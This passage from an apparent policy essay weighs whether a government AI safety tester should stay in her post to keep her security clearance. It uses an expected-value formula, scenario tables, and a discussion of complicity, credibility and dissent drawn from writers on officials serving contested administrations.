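A tester can weigh the clearance by comparing the time it might save later with the cost of staying now. A simple formula, which does not come from any of these writers, uses five quantities:

- *D* is the number of months of delay she avoids by staying.
- *p* is the chance that a government restores the work and wants her to do it.
- *v* is the value of a month of her cleared work.
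- *W* is the number of months she has to stay.
- *c* is the net monthly cost of staying, after counting the useful work she does meanwhile.

The clearance justifies staying only if:

*pDv* > *Wc*

The left side is the expected benefit of being ready sooner, and the right side is the total downside of staying, including stress, lost pay and better work she could do elsewhere. She can use any measure of value, such as how much her work reduces the risk of a disaster, as long as she uses the same one for *v* and *c*. If her current job is already more valuable than the alternatives, *c* is zero or negative, and she should stay whether or not she has a clearance.

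Suppose she is deciding at the start of December 2026 whether to stay until January 20, 2029, about 25.5 months later. She puts *p*, the chance that the next government will want her, at 0.5. If leaving would mean waiting eight months for a new clearance, staying saves her an expected four months of cleared work (0.5 × 8), or about 16% of the time she would stay. The clearance therefore justifies staying only if the loss from each month in post is worth less than 16% of a month of cleared work, or roughly three working days.

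If she could get her clearance back in one month, staying would save an expected half a month. The limit would then fall to about 2%, or less than half a working day per month.

For example, suppose her research at a university would be half as valuable as restored classified work. If her current job is 25% as valuable as the classified work, she loses 25% of *v* for each month she stays, so she should leave even if she faces an eight-month delay. If her current job is 40% as valuable, she loses 10% per month, so she should stay to avoid an eight-month delay but not to avoid a one-month delay.

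The one-month figure is more realistic for someone with final eligibility and nothing new in her background. If she left in December 2026 and returned in January 2029, she would have been away slightly too long for the old 24-month limit, but well within the new five-year limit, which should apply by then. If there is a 20% chance that the old limit still applies because the reform is late, her average delay is 2.4 months (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1) and the limit on *c* is about 5%. The 20% is a guess, but the limit on *c* stays below 10% unless that chance is more than about 59%.

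The even chance of returning is also a guess. It may be optimistic, since the administration quickly dropped Collin Burns and none of CAISSI's teams was hiring in September 2026. If *p* is 0.25, every limit is half as high. Staying could also make a later government less likely to want her. After Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, political appointees at the Justice Department feared that their ties to the administration would damage their careers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Appointees Scramble for New Jobs After Midterm Defeat*. A career engineer has less reason to worry, but a manager who publicly defended the administration's testing might face the same suspicion.

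The value of cleared work, *v*, should include only what she cannot do without a clearance. If she could spend the waiting period on unclassified tests that are 60% as valuable, each month of delay would lose only the remaining 40%. The 16% limit would then fall to about 6% of the full value of a month of classified work.

### How different circumstances change the result

| Situation | *D* (months) | *p* | *W* (months) | *c* must be below |
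|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wait for a new clearance | 8 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 16% of *v* |
| Light re-vetting | 1 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 2% |
| Full investigation of someone with close foreign ties | 12 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 24% |
| Clearance processed alongside six months of other preparation | 2 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 4% |
| Work restored only in January 2033 | 8 | 0.5 | 73.5 | 5% |
| First clearance due in two months | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 175% |

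A specialist who is a naturalized US citizen may have the most to lose if she needs a full investigation, because it could take a year. Under the new standards, she too might need only a form and fingerprints. But if she spends two years at a university with many foreign colleagues, her new contacts could prompt further questions.

A clearance delays a project only if everything else is ready first. After a conditional offer, an agency can process a tester's clearance while other officials negotiate with AI developers, find secure rooms and get funding. If that work takes six months, an eight-month clearance delays the project by only two more. Recruitment before the offer can also be slow. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists burdensome hiring procedures and uncompetitive pay among the main obstacles to recruiting AI specialists.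 Keeping a tester in post also avoids the hiring delay, but that would be true even if she had no clearance.

If the work resumes only in 2033, a tester who left in December 2026 will need a full investigation even under the new standards, because she will have been away for more than five years. She would have to stay for more than six years to avoid that, so a long wait makes the clearance a weaker reason to stay.

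The result is very different for a tester who expects a decision on her first clearance soon. If she leaves before the decision, she has no eligibility that a later employer can use. If she waits two more months, she could avoid about seven months of delay in 2029, and staying would be worthwhile even if she lost more from each month of waiting than a month of cleared work is worth. Once she has her eligibility, she can leave. This assumes that she can predict the decision date and that a later investigation would have to start over. If DCSA could reuse much of the unfinished one, she would save less time by staying.

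A short stay can also help someone who is already cleared. If she leaves in April 2027 instead of December 2026, the old 24-month limit would run until April 2029, giving the new president almost three months to bring her back. The extra four months would matter only if the old limit still applied. With a 20% chance of that, she saves an expected 0.7 months of cleared work (0.2 × 0.5 × 7), so staying is worthwhile only if *c* is below 17.5% of *v*. Staying four months for the clearance is therefore much easier to justify than staying two years.

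#### A crisis before 2029

The current administration might itself need more testers. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis in which officials want her help, and a month of cleared work during it is worth ten ordinary months. If re-vetting her would take a month, staying is worth an extra two months of ordinary cleared work (0.2 × 1 × 10). Adding this to the half-month from the light re-vetting case raises the limit from 2% to about 10%.

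This is a substantial increase, but most of it disappears if the president would give her temporary access within days. The increase also depends on where she works. NSA leads classified cyber testing, so in a crisis over a model's hacking ability, an NSA tester's clearance would be more valuable than that of a CAISI engineer with no role in that testing.

#### A whole team leaving together

If ten testers are deciding whether to leave together, the benefit and the downside of staying are both ten times as large, so the limits do not change. They change if one person can keep the others' work going. If one cleared expert who stayed would be as useful to a new team as three ordinary testers, the benefit would triple while the downside stayed the same. Her limits would be about 47% for an eight-month delay and 6% for a one-month delay. A second expert would add less, and a tenth very little.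 Clearance delays can therefore justify one or two people staying, but they are a poor reason for a whole team to stay.

Keeping a small core could weaken a protest, though. Clark found that more than a hundred officials resigned on principle during Trump's first term, many of them together. She argues that joint action is most powerful when senior officials threaten to resign to prevent an abuse. Joe Spielberger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Washington Times (2024) that mass resignations had been effective against Trump. Testers in a small technical office have less political power than cabinet officials, but a joint threat could still matter if the government could not run its classified benchmark without them.

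### Complicity, credibility and freedom to speak

The formula weighs the drawbacks of staying against the benefits. But some people think that working for a government that does serious wrong is unacceptable even if they can do some good there. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, examines this dilemma through two lawyers who stayed in the Nazi government and could both claim to have reduced its harm. He tests their record against the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that obedience is support, whatever the official intends. He chose an extreme case to make the dilemma clear, and citing it here does not imply that an AI testing office is comparable. Still, a tester whose superiors told her to falsify a result would face a version of the same dilemma, and the months she might save on a clearance in 2029 would be a poor reason to comply.

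Officials can also lend a government credibility without doing anything dishonest. *A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Newland, 2021) describes Newland's two years at the Justice Department office that reviews draft presidential orders. She stayed after the 2016 election because she feared what her replacement would do. She made some orders less harmful, but this also made them more acceptable to the courts. She left in late 2018, after she began to doubt her judgement. After the 2020 election, when Trump's campaign lacked skilled lawyers and kept losing in court, she concluded that she and her colleagues should have resigned together at the start.

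A reply in The Dispatch disputed that the administration would have lost its cases without elite lawyers, arguing that Newland overestimated what such lawyers can do for a worthless case. The disagreement matters for AI testing because a tester's departure puts pressure on the government only if it cannot easily replace her skills. But her presence could make the testing more credible even if her skills made little difference to the results. Developers and most of the public cannot see the evidence behind NSA's classified decisions, so they may trust those decisions partly because respected scientists work on them. If officials buried a dangerous result or applied the benchmark unfairly, those scientists' reputations would help to hide the misconduct. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

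A tester may tell herself that she is responsible only for her own honest work. Executive Functions' *How Should a DOJ Political Appointee Think About a Trump-Weaponized DOJ?* treats this attitude as a rationalisation when officials use it to ignore the politicisation of their department. Newland suggests asking whether an official who stays has objected as much as she could. Newland began to doubt that she herself had when her department gave her an award. A tester who says she is staying to keep the tests honest should be able to name bad decisions she has opposed.

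Planning to be useful in 2029 can make it harder for a tester to object now. Newland writes of the "effectiveness trap", a phrase from a 1968 essay on the Vietnam War about officials who keep quiet now to keep their influence for later. A clearance gives a tester a similar reason to avoid conflict, because she can always tell herself that being ready for the next government matters more. People who are strongly attached to their work may find this reasoning especially persuasive. In *Civil servant exodus*, dozens of federal employees whom Kucinskas and Zylan interviewed during Trump's first term described their jobs as a calling. Newland also notes that it is easy to make life difficult for an employee with a clearance, even one who has done nothing wrong.

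Testers who leave can speak more freely about unclassified matters. Those who stay risk retaliation, and the two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISSI's ties to the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff, according to ABC News. But a former tester who hopes to return may hesitate to criticise the government. In August 2026 the Defense Department revoked the eligibility of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, and accused him of leaking classified information about the new Air Force One. A few weeks earlier, the New York Times had quoted his criticism of how the president was using the plane, according to *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (Albert L, 2026). Kendall said the accusation mystified him. Such cases may make former officials more cautious, even if the criticism was not the reason for the revocation.

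A tester who stays can reduce some of these drawbacks. Clark reports that the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes advised officials to decide in advance which orders they would refuse, and to record their dissent in the least classified form available. In AI testing, a note recording that a manager overruled the testers could be unclassified if it contained no secrets, and could then reach many more people than a classified memo with the technical details.

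### Who should give the clearance most weight

| Official | Is the clearance a good reason to stay? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New recruit who expects a decision soon | Yes, until the decision | She has no eligibility to use later |
| Only cleared expert who can explain a test to successors | Yes, if staying costs her little | Other people's work depends on hers |
| Cleared specialist with close foreign ties and no outside sponsor | Sometimes | A full investigation could take a year |
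| Ordinary cleared tester | Rarely | She can probably return after light re-vetting |
| Tester with a cleared job offer elsewhere | No | Her new employer can take over her clearance |
| Engineer who runs only unclassified tests | No | Her work does not require access |
| Tester likely to lose her job in a dispute | No | Staying could damage her record |

Experts whom successors depend on are more likely to work at NNSA or NSA than at CAISI, which leads unclassified evaluations. A nuclear weapons specialist who helped write the indicators for Anthropic's classifier, for instance, would be hard to replace. But she could move to a weapons laboratory and keep her clearance, so she has a strong reason to stay only if the laboratory would not let her continue the AI work. If she takes a buyout, she should arrange her new post first, because the Energy Department debriefs employees three days before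 their paid leave begins, according to ClearanceJobs.

A tester in a dispute with her superiors may have reason to leave sooner if she wants to keep her clearance. Standard Form 86 requires applicants for a clearance to disclose whether an employer fired them in the past seven years, or whether they quit after learning they were about to be fired. Protect Democracy notes that neither is automatically disqualifying, but that adjudicators can count unwillingness to follow rules against an applicant. A tester who resigns before the dispute reaches that point has less to explain in 2029. If she stays, she may be able to challenge a dismissal more easily than a resignation, and the law protects most career employees who refuse to obey an illegal order. That protection does not cover employees of NSA, where testers have the most classified work to lose.
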